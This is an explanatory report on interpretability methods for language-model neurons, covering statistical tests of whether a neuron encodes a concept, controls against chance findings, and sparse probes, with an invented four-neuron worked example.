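# Testing whether a neuron encodes a concept and measuring how much it contributes to the logits

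## Neurons, concepts and logits

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. Many thousands of small computing units, called neurons, help compute these scores. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, have long tried to find the neurons associated with particular concepts, such as French text or a plural subject. They commonly do this in two ways. One is to collect inputs with and without the concept and check whether a neuron's output differs between them. The other is to start from the scores for the next word and work back to how much each neuron raised or lowered them. The two methods often pick out different neurons because of how neurons are connected to the rest of the model.

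### The path through one neuron

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of rare ones. A token usually includes the space before it, which is why " are" and " is" are written with a leading space below. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers fixed in training. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies a small open model called Pythia-70m and reports that it has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and 512 numbers in each vector.

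Those 512 numbers are the start of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each position in the text. Every layer of the model then contributes to it through an attention block and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"). The attention block consists of several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions. The MLP block works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the stream; each adds a vector to it:

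stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

At the top of the model, the stream is therefore the starting vector plus everything the components added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats this sum as central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into separate contributions. These contributions are not independent, however, since each component computes its addition from what the earlier ones left in the stream.

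A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. There are a lot of them: pythia-1b, the model at the centre of *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, about 131,000 in all. In the standard design every neuron has two fixed vectors, its input weights and its output weights, and does the following at each position:

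activation = g(stream · input weights)

vector added to the stream = activation × output weights

The dot in the first line is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. It is large when the stream, which the model first normalises, points the same way as the input weights. The function g is the nonlinearity, and its output is the activation, a single number. The simplest common choice of g, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training fixes the output weights, so the text affects only how far the neuron moves the stream along a fixed line.

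Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use the word "neuron" only for values taken after the nonlinearity. This restriction matters because, without a nonlinearity, one could rotate the coordinates of a hidden vector and undo the rotation at the next step without changing the output, so no single coordinate would mean anything in particular. A nonlinearity that acts on each number separately removes this freedom and makes the individual coordinates worth studying. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the components that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb form that matches the subject. They needed about a hundred times fewer neurons than coordinates of the MLP block's output, which is the vector computed by applying the output weights to the neurons.

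Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. The input's dot product with one set passes through a nonlinearity and is then multiplied by its dot product with the other, so the activation can be large and negative as well as large and positive. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studies one such neuron in Gemma 2B. An attention head in layer 13 writes the grammatical number of the subject into the residual stream at the last position, and neuron 2069 in the same layer responds to this signal. Its activation is positive when the subject is plural, which promotes tokens such as " are" and " were", and negative when the subject is singular, which reverses the effect of its output weights and promotes " is", " has" and " was".

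After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more, usually by subtracting the mean of its numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, called the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

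A single logit means little by itself, because adding 5 to all of them changes no probability. Differences do have a meaning. The total in the softmax cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

logit(" are") − logit(" is") = log( p(" are") / p(" is") )

A difference of zero makes the two verbs equally likely, and a difference of 0.69 makes " are" twice as likely as " is". Yao and colleagues measured agreement by this difference, on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". In the fully trained pythia-1b, the correct verb led the wrong one by 3.48 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1.

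### Two questions about a neuron

A neuron has an input side and an output side, so a researcher can ask two separate questions about it. The first is whether its activation differs between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. The second is how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of a given token, or the difference between two logits.

Testing whether a neuron encodes a concept requires its activations on a set of labelled inputs, but not its output weights. Labels are unnecessary for measuring how much the neuron contributes to the logits, which depends on its activation, its output weights and whatever lies between them and the logits. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, find the same split in how researchers check written descriptions of neurons. Some metrics measure how well a description matches the inputs that activate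 the neuron. Others measure how the generated text changes when the neuron's activation is altered.

A "yes" to the first question does not carry over to the second. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about what a network represents on a scale of six levels. At the bottom, some decoder predicts the concept from the activations better than a guess made without them. Near the top, an intervention on the representation changes the model's behaviour by the route the researcher claimed. A classifier that predicts a label from activations only reaches the lower part of the scale. Shi and colleagues have a good argument for keeping it there: even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, make a wide range of input properties readable in this way. So information can be present in the activations without any later part of the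 model using it. Solinsky and Pakhomov ran into this in Pythia-70m, which marks more features on plural nouns than turn out to affect the verb. (Their features are directions that a second network extracted from the activations, not neurons, but the point is the same.)

A neuron can also contribute to the logits without encoding a particular concept. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by their estimated influence on the next token across ten million prompts. Seventeen neurons ranked among the top five of their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts. These neurons plainly matter to the output, but their broad influence makes them poor candidates for detectors of any one concept.

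### What "binary" and "logit" refer to

Both words cause trouble here, because each has several uses and a single paper may contain more than one.

"Binary" can describe three different things. The first is the concept label a researcher gives each input, such as whether its subject is plural, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is an activation after a researcher applies a threshold, which leaves only whether the neuron fired. Feldhus and Kopf, for example, count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive, which treats 0.1 and 3.0 alike. The third is the verdict on whether the neuron is a "plural neuron".

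Comparing a neuron's activations with yes-or-no concept labels can give a continuous score, such as AUROC, the chance that a random input with the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random input without it. Papers that give a pass-or-fail verdict use different tests, so a "concept neuron" in one paper may well fail the test in another. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use activations alone. They break a neuron's weights into parts, describe each part in words, and have a language model write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that do not. The part passes if the neuron's average peak activation is higher on the fitting texts and a statistical test puts the chance of such a result by luck below 5%. Shilov and colleagues use the model's output. A group of neurons passes on a prompt if the layers containing it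 matter to the prediction, removing the group shifts the model's predictions by more than a set amount, and keeping it while removing most of the other neurons in those layers leaves the predictions nearly unchanged. The survey by Barez and colleagues sets a stricter standard than either, requiring evidence from both activations and output. By that standard, a neuron corresponds to "blue" if it is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its activation.

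"Logit" has two uses. One is the model's raw score for a possible next token, as above. The other comes from statistics, where the logit of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the concept label from activations. It often computes this log-odds value before converting it to a yes or no, and many papers use "logit" for this number too. This report uses "probe score" instead. The language model's own weights produce the token's logit, and the model never uses the probe's separate weights. A neuron can therefore have a large weight in a probe for plural subjects without affecting the logit of " are".

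### Neurons that mix concepts

Most neurons do not stand for a single concept, which makes both methods harder. Geva and colleagues examined a small language model in 2020 and found that its neurons fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with three features in a plane. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart. Suppose the first feature is present with strength *t* and the others are absent. Projecting onto the first direction gives *t*. Projecting onto either of the others gives −*t*/2, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the network recovers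 all three values exactly. When all three features are present at equal strength, however, the directions cancel and the result is the same as if no feature were present. Sharing dimensions therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together, but each neuron is one axis of the plane and so responds to at least two of the three features.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a network stores two features along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to its two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Some neurons that seem to encode two concepts may instead respond to a single word form. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron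 that is active for both lenders and riversides, which may just be responding to the word form "bank". Across models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found more overlap between two meanings of one word than between two words with the same meaning.

In a search for a plural neuron, a high activation on "The keys to the cabinet" could be partly a response to keys, to cabinets or to the phrase as a whole. Researchers usually address this by comparing prompts that differ in grammatical number and as little else as possible.

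Even with mixed neurons, researchers have linked some model behaviors to small sets of neurons. Arora and colleagues kept about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B active, set the others to their average values, and found the model's preference for the correct verb almost unchanged. Shilov and colleagues traced the choice between "is" and "are" after "there" to nine neurons. When they removed these nine, the model's continuation of "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" changed from "are" to "is".

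### Four invented neurons

This invented example has four neurons and simple numbers, so readers can follow both methods by hand. The concept is "the subject is plural". Five prompts have a plural subject and five have a singular one, and all stop just before the verb. The activations come from the last position, where the model predicts the next token, and the output to explain is logit(" are") − logit(" is"). Within each group, the activations are listed from highest to lowest.

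| Neuron | Activations, plural subject | Mean | Activations, singular subject | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3, 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 2.0 |

Neurons A and C are active on plural subjects and nearly inactive on singular ones. Neuron D is active on singular subjects and nearly inactive on plural ones. Neuron B is active on both, and its mean activation barely differs between them.

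A real study would need more than one pair of verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov warn that " is" and " are" differ from other verbs in more than number, since both also introduce forms such as "is running", and a neuron related to those forms could be mistaken for a number neuron. They therefore measure agreement over many verb pairs.

The activations and labels are enough to test whether each of the four neurons encodes the concept, but measuring how much each contributes to the logits also requires output weights, which the table doesn't include. A and C have nearly the same means, yet one could push the model towards " are" while the other pushes it towards " is" or has no effect on the choice.

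## Testing one neuron for a concept, yes or no

The simplest way to test a neuron for a concept is to use its activation as a guess about the concept label and count how often the guess is right. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) treats a whole network this way, as a collection of binary classifiers with one unit each, and ranks the units by how well they pick out sentences that contain a concept. Later studies differ in the details, but the procedure usually goes like this:

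1. Collect inputs with the concept and inputs without it, and give each one its concept label.
2. Choose the position at which to read the neuron.
3. Run the model on every input and record the activation at that position.
4. On some of the inputs, choose a threshold, or train a classifier that has the activation as its only variable.
5. Score the result on the remaining, held-out inputs.
6. Compare the score with a standard set in advance, and return a yes or a no.

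Step 4 offers limited choice. The usual classifier, logistic regression, computes a probe score of *w* × activation + *b* and outputs "yes" when the score is positive. With only one activation, this is the same as setting a threshold at −*b*/*w*, with the sign of *w* determining whether activations above or below it count as a yes.

The choice of position in step 2 can change the result. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* uses a unit's highest response anywhere in the sentence, while *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses only the response at the final token, before the nonlinearity. A neuron that is active on "keys" but inactive by the end of the sentence could pass the test using the maximum and fail it using the final token. Taking the maximum also gives longer sentences more chances of a high value, so the two groups of inputs should have similar lengths.

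### Scoring the four invented neurons

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a rule labels correctly, and it depends on the threshold. AUROC, which needs no threshold, compares every input that has the concept with every input that lacks it. It is the share of these pairs in which the input with the concept has the higher activation, counting ties as half.

Information gain measures how much less uncertain the label becomes once the researcher knows which side of the threshold an activation falls on:

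information gain = H(label) − H(label, given the side)

Here H is the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is one bit for a label that splits evenly between yes and no. The standardised mean difference compares the gap between the two groups with the spread inside them:

standardised mean difference = (mean with the concept − mean without it) / pooled standard deviation

The table below applies these scores to the four invented neurons and their ten prompts. One rule guesses "plural" when the activation is above zero ("fires at all"), and the other when it is at least 1.0. For simplicity, there are no held-out prompts.

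| Neuron | Accuracy, fires at all | Accuracy, threshold 1.0 | AUROC | Information gain, best threshold | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 bit | 3.4 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.11 bits | 0.3 |
| C | 70% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 bit | 5.9 |
| D | 20% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 bit | −7.8 |

Neuron C fires on all five plural prompts but also weakly on three singular ones, so counting any positive activation as plural gets only seven of the ten right and underrates the neuron. A threshold of 1.0 gets all ten right because it falls between the neuron's highest singular activation, 0.7, and its lowest plural one, 1.6. Neuron B activates more strongly on the plural prompt in 15 of its 25 plural-singular pairs, which is hardly better than guessing.

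Neuron D activates less on the plural prompt in every pair. That makes it a perfect inverse detector, since a rule that guesses "singular" when D's activation is at least 1.0, and "plural" otherwise, gets all ten prompts right. Information gain ignores direction and gives D the maximum score, but a search that keeps only high AUROCs would discard it. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, uses 1 − AUROC for neurons whose activations on the concept are mostly negative. This catches gated neurons that signal a concept with a negative value, but it would still miss D, whose activations on plural subjects are low rather than negative. In real models, Arora and colleagues list neurons with AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.000 for the language of the output, though they found no single neuron that controls the language.

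AUROC has another weakness, which only appears when the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the ten inputs in a thousand that mention a pet, but a researcher tests it with labels that mark only the five that mention dogs. AUROC falls only from 1.000 to 0.997, even though the label is much too narrow, because the neuron is inactive on nearly all the inputs without the label. The F1 score falls from 1.00 to 0.67. It combines precision, the share of inputs activating the neuron that have the label, with recall, the share of labeled inputs that activate the neuron.

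Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by either deleting half of a concept's labels or adding false ones. AUROC and the plain difference in means each failed at least one check, while F1, correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both. The problem is milder when equal numbers of inputs have and lack the concept, since deleting half the labels would then lower a perfect AUROC to about 0.83.

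*ExpertLens* (2025) scores each neuron by the area under the precision-recall curve, also called average precision, and counts the neuron as an "expert" on a concept if its score exceeds a cutoff. The paper tries cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.9, so the number of experts depends heavily on a choice unrelated to the model.

### Luck among many neurons

A perfect score on ten prompts is weak evidence if the researcher searched a whole model to find it. If a neuron's activations are unrelated to grammatical number, the five plural prompts are equally likely to occupy any five of the ten ranks when the activations are sorted. Of the 252 possible sets of five ranks, only the top five and the bottom five separate the plural prompts perfectly from the singular ones. An unrelated neuron therefore has a 2/252, or 0.8%, chance of a perfect score in one direction or the other.

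*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) examines several models, including Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 in all. If none of these neurons had anything to do with number, about 2,760 would still separate the ten prompts perfectly by chance. (Correlations between neurons make this count more variable but don't change its average.) Testing those neurons on another ten held-out prompts would help, but about 11 would separate the new prompts in the same direction, also by chance. With 20 prompts in the original test, the expected number of neurons that separate them by chance falls to about four, and with 30 it falls below 0.01.

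The standard remedy is to correct for multiple tests, for example with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For Gemma 3 4B, an overall rate of 5% becomes a threshold of about 1.4 in ten million for each neuron. A neuron that perfectly separated 26 prompts, 13 of each kind, would not meet this threshold, but one that perfectly separated 28, 14 of each kind, would.

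Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when many neurons carry nearly the same signal. An alternative is to shuffle the labels, rescore every neuron, record the best score, and repeat this many times. The best real score must beat at least 95% of the best shuffled scores. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied this test to 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, mostly attention heads, looking for places where the distances between demographic groups match the distances between those groups' survey answers. To pass, the best of 1,024 heads had to exceed a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. The best heads passed, but their scores were still inflated. For groups defined by age and party, the best head scored 0.74 on the data used to choose it, and between 0.59 and 0.63 when Robbani used separate data for choosing and scoring.

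A result that survives correction for multiple tests may still not come from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which an uncorrected analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Several components of the activations correlate, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether the review is positive, and a simple probe predicts this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but it would not catch a result that is far above chance yet no better than in a randomised network. For such cases, the paper recommends running the same analysis on the trained network and a randomised one and comparing the results.

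### Control tasks and harder negatives

A neuron or probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, most often because it tracks a word that happens to occur with the concept. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from memorising words. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

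A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 points for the larger one, so the larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but objects to the design of this one. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The control is therefore a different and rather trivial kind of task, on which a pure memoriser does best, so the gap between the two accuracies is hard to interpret.

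More recent controls target shortcuts specific to the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying states from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUROC on average in Llama 3.1 8B, a gap that position alone cannot explain.

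A probe can score well by memorising its labels, but a threshold on one neuron can memorise very little. A misleadingly high score is more likely to come from searching over many neurons and concepts, because some pairs can match by chance. A suitable control therefore repeats the entire search on randomised labels. *Induction Meets Biology* does this, recording the best AUROC that each neuron reaches on any concept.

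Shuffling the labels cannot reveal that a neuron tracks the wrong property, though. If every plural prompt contains "keys" and every singular one "key", a neuron that responds to the word "keys" will pass with a perfect score. The test therefore also needs negatives that keep the word but remove the concept, such as "The cabinet with the keys", whose subject is singular. A neuron that responds to the word will fire on this prompt, while one that encodes plural subjects should not.

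### Calibrated concept profiles

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, builds negatives of this kind into a full measuring procedure and applies it to Python code. The model is OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 24 layers of 6,144 neurons, or 147,456 in all. The concepts are 188 elements of the language, such as the "for" loop and the built-in function "len". A program generates the prompts in three sets:

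- Set A contains the element in its role, for example "for" at the start of a loop.
- Set B contains the same token outside that role: in a comment, a string or part of a name, or in another grammatical role, as in the list comprehension `[x for x in y]`.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any particular element.

Variable names, nesting and neighbouring statements vary at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. Wilam reads every neuron at the first token of the element and converts the activation into units of that neuron's ordinary spread:

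*z* = (activation − μ₀) / σ₀

profile entry = mean *z* over set A − mean *z* over set B

The mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ come from set C. Wilam computes them separately for 20 kinds of position, since a neuron may behave differently on a keyword near the start of a prompt and on a symbol near its end. An entry of 2 means that the neuron's average activation is higher in set A than in set B by twice σ₀. The standardised mean difference instead divides by the spread within the test prompts, which shrinks when a researcher writes similar prompts, whereas σ₀ is unaffected.

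To measure noise, Wilam draws sets A and B twice. Both draws use the same eight basic code shapes for each element, but different names and surroundings. The noise unit is the distance between the two profiles, √(2(1 − cosine)). Wilam states differences between two elements, or between two stages of training, as multiples of this unit. Because the two draws share their code shapes, the unit understates the full uncertainty. Wilam found it too small for confidence intervals and computes those by resampling the shapes.

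Nine checks then decide how far to trust the profiles on a given model.

| Check | Procedure | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated draw | Compare the profiles from the two draws | Median cosine 0.986 |
| 2. Convergence | Add prompts until the profile settles | 56 of 720 prompts are enough at the median |
| 3. Length | Lengthen the prompts | Affects a median 2.4% of an element's neurons, but 49% for "for" |
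| 4. Mixture | Change the proportions of the surroundings | Profile moves by a median 2.34 noise units |
| 5. Calibration | Compare the intervals with the gap between draws | Intervals too narrow for 33 of 188 elements |
| 6. Companions | Compare the neighbouring statements in A and B | Largest gaps 0.19 to 0.68, against a limit of 0.15 |
| 7a. Shuffled labels | Mix up A and B | Real profile 10.7 times the 95th percentile of shuffled ones |
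| 7b. Split halves | Compare two halves of the same set | Real profile 12.8 times the 95th percentile |
| 8. Smallest spread | Change the minimum allowed σ₀ | Profile moves by at most 0.035 noise units |

Only checks 7a and 7b can rule out a reading, and all 31 elements on which Wilam could run them passed both. The other seven checks limit what a researcher may claim. Check 6 matters most for the "for" loop and seven other compound statements, because their A and B prompts differ in the surrounding statements as well as in the token's role. Part of the profile therefore comes from those surrounding statements. Correcting for this moved the profile of "with" by 5.5 noise units.

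Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for an element (7,373 neurons) that element's carriers. Two random sets of this size would share 5% of their members. The carriers of "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension share about a quarter, compared with 87% for two draws of the same loop. The model has separate tokens for "for" with and without a space before it, and when both begin a loop, their carriers share 49%. An element's carriers therefore depend on both the token and its role.

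Wilam also set the carriers to zero and measured the model's loss at positions where the grammar fixes the next token. This raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size, which corresponds to lowering the correct token's probability by about a third. For 14 of the 16 elements tested, zeroing the carriers raised the loss more than zeroing the average random set. For "try", the extra loss was 5.95 nats, which corresponds to dividing the correct token's probability by almost 400.

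This method is much more careful than computing a single AUROC on a handful of prompts, but it ranks neurons and doesn't really establish whether each one encodes the concept. The 5% rule selects 7,373 neurons for every element, whether a hundred or fifty thousand respond to it. It selects that many even in an untrained copy of the model, although the two draws then agree on only 28% of them, compared with 84% at the first trained checkpoint. The list of carriers also depends on which positions count as ordinary. With fewer kinds of position, the carriers overlapped with the original ones by only 73% to 87%. So far Wilam has tried the method on one model and one programming language.

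### What a yes or no discards

A threshold shows only whether an activation is above or below it. If a neuron's activation is about 0 on German text, 2 on French and 4 on Spanish, the activation is enough to identify French text. But if German and Spanish are equally common, the neuron's AUROC for "French or not" is 0.5 and its mean difference is zero.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for such bands of activation. Their "neurons" are single numbers in the vector that a layer passes on, not units inside the MLP block. For each class of text, they selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations. More than 60% of the neurons selected for positive film reviews were also selected for negative ones. However, a neuron's activations within each class followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and for many of the selected neurons the two classes'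 curves had different centres.

The NeuronLens method assigns a concept to a range of a neuron's activations instead of the whole neuron. The range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the neuron's mean activation for that concept, which covers 98.76% of a normal distribution. To suppress the concept, NeuronLens sets the neuron to zero only when its activation falls inside the range. This damaged the target concept about as much as always setting the neuron to zero, and it reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points.

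A neuron's activation ranges for different concepts often overlap. In a test with four categories of news, neuron 480 of GPT-2 had partly separate ranges, whereas neuron 675 had nearly the same range for all four. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures the separation with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance. The score is 0 if a neuron's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if the distributions never overlap. On five datasets, the average score for the neurons examined in Gemma-2-2B was between 0.31 and 0.41. Activation ranges therefore recover some of the information that a yes-or-no test discards, but a typical neuron's ranges still overlap considerably.

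Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, object to thresholds for a different reason: most of a neuron's influence comes from activations that a high threshold would ignore. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier in which each "neuron" is a channel that scans the whole picture. They set each channel to zero in turn and measured how the accuracy and loss changed on every image. One popular method describes a channel using the 15 images that activate it most strongly, but the top 15 images accounted for an average of 0.26% of a channel's total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%.

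Their alternative describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

activation ≈ *w*₁ × P(dog) + *w*₂ × P(pet) + …

Each P is the probability that the concept is present in the image, taken from labels or from a second model. An explanation may use up to ten concepts. Oikarinen and Weng call this the inverse of a linear probe, because it predicts the activation from the concepts. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. A test for "snow" would give a yes for this channel but miss its response to dogs.

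They then scored the explanations on images not used to write them. In ResNet-50, the predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, twice that of the best earlier method. They also replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones and measured how much of the neuron's effect remained, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the neuron's average activation. The mean score was 0.07, so although a weighted list of concepts describes a neuron better than a single yes does, it preserves little of the neuron's effect on the network.

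### Searching a model that outputs no words

The one-neuron test doesn't use the model's output, so it works in any layer, and the concept can be one the model can't output. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied the test to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from hospital emergency departments and had it predict outcomes such as death in hospital or admission to intensive care. The concepts were diagnostic codes, which TabPFN never outputs. As neurons, they used the individual numbers in the vectors that its layers pass on, 2,304 in total across 12 layers.

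For each neuron and code, Knauer and Rodner computed the mutual information, which is information gain without a fixed threshold. It can pick up a band in the middle of the range that AUROC would miss. They turned it into two further scores:

surprisal = −log(share of neurons with at least as much information about the code)

selectivity = surprisal for this code / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all codes

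This measure of selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's. A value of 1 means the neuron stands out for one code on the list and no other.

Testing against labels also allows a significance test, because there is a clear null hypothesis that the activations and labels are unrelated. For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner picked the neuron-label pair with the best combined result on both scores and corrected for the number of pairs. Two of the four pairs were significant. The strongest was a neuron in the last layer with a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations. No neuron had a higher selectivity, so none responded to only one diagnosis.

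Selectivity alone decided these verdicts, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge. Surprisal contributed nothing because it depends only on a neuron's rank, and for each code some neuron ranks first even if all of them are noise. Ranking first among *N* neurons has a *p*-value of 1/*N*, and the correction multiplies this by twice the number of neurons times the number of codes, which always gives more than 1. Knauer and Rodner's formula for selectivity's *p*-value assumes that a neuron's scores for different codes are independent, which is doubtful when one code is a subtype of another.

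*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a follow-up, fixes both problems. It measures saliency, the strength of the link between a neuron and a code, by mutual information instead of rank. To estimate what chance would produce, it shuffles the patient records while keeping each record's codes together, then compares the real scores with the highest shuffled scores. In a newer version of TabPFN, less than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for any code. Sparse probes, which choose a small group of neurons together, missed the most selective neuron-code pairs found by testing neurons one at a time.

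## Choosing a group of neurons with a sparse probe

Some concepts can be detected only from a combination of neurons. "Social security" means something different from its two separate words, so a language model has to recognise the pair. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found three neurons in one layer that are active on this phrase. Each is also active on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, so a threshold on any one of them gives false alarms. But the unrelated phrases differ for each neuron, and the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the test.

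A sparse probe is a way to find such groups. It extends the one-neuron classifier to many neurons, each with its own weight, and sets most of the weights to zero:

probe score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Each *a* is a neuron's activation and each *w* its weight. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the concept is present, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

### How a penalty removes neurons

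A model usually has far more neurons than a researcher has labelled inputs. Without some restriction, logistic regression can then almost always separate the training inputs perfectly, even if no neuron has anything to do with the concept. The most common restriction is an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of every weight. Training looks for the weights that minimise

−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ Σ |w|

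The first sum runs over the inputs, where *y* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. This sum is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. The second sum runs over the neurons. The researcher chooses λ, the penalty for one unit of weight. Many programs take C = 1/λ instead, so a larger C means a weaker penalty.

Under this penalty, a neuron's weight is exactly zero whenever

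| Σ (p − y) × activation | ≤ λ

The sum on the left measures how closely the neuron's activation follows the errors that the probe makes without it. If including the neuron would reduce those errors too little to outweigh the penalty on its weight, the probe sets that weight to zero. This excludes neurons unrelated to the concept and informative neurons whose information the probe already gets from others.

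A probe trained with an L2 penalty, λ Σ w², has smaller weights but keeps nearly all of its neurons. Raising a weight from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the L1 sum but only 0.01 to the L2 sum, so L2 barely penalizes small weights.

The alternative is to fix the number of neurons, *k*, and search for the best group of that size. Trying every group is rarely practical because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion groups of three. So researchers usually rank the neurons by some score, keep the top *k*, and train a new probe on only those.

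### Finding neurons in a haystack

Gurnee and colleagues made the second approach popular. They studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 features, including the language of a text, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. For each feature and layer, they compared several ways of choosing a group of one to eight neurons. The table shows the F1 score on held-out text, taken from the best layer and averaged over models and features.

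| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 8 neurons | Time per probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Largest difference in mean activation | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Largest weights in an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Search for the provably best group | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 s |

The search often hit its one-minute limit before proving that its group was the best, which may be why the L1 ranking scores slightly higher at eight neurons. Comparing two averages works nearly as well as methods that need far more computation. Even eight random neurons score 0.755, so a fairly good score is weak evidence that a probe has found special neurons.

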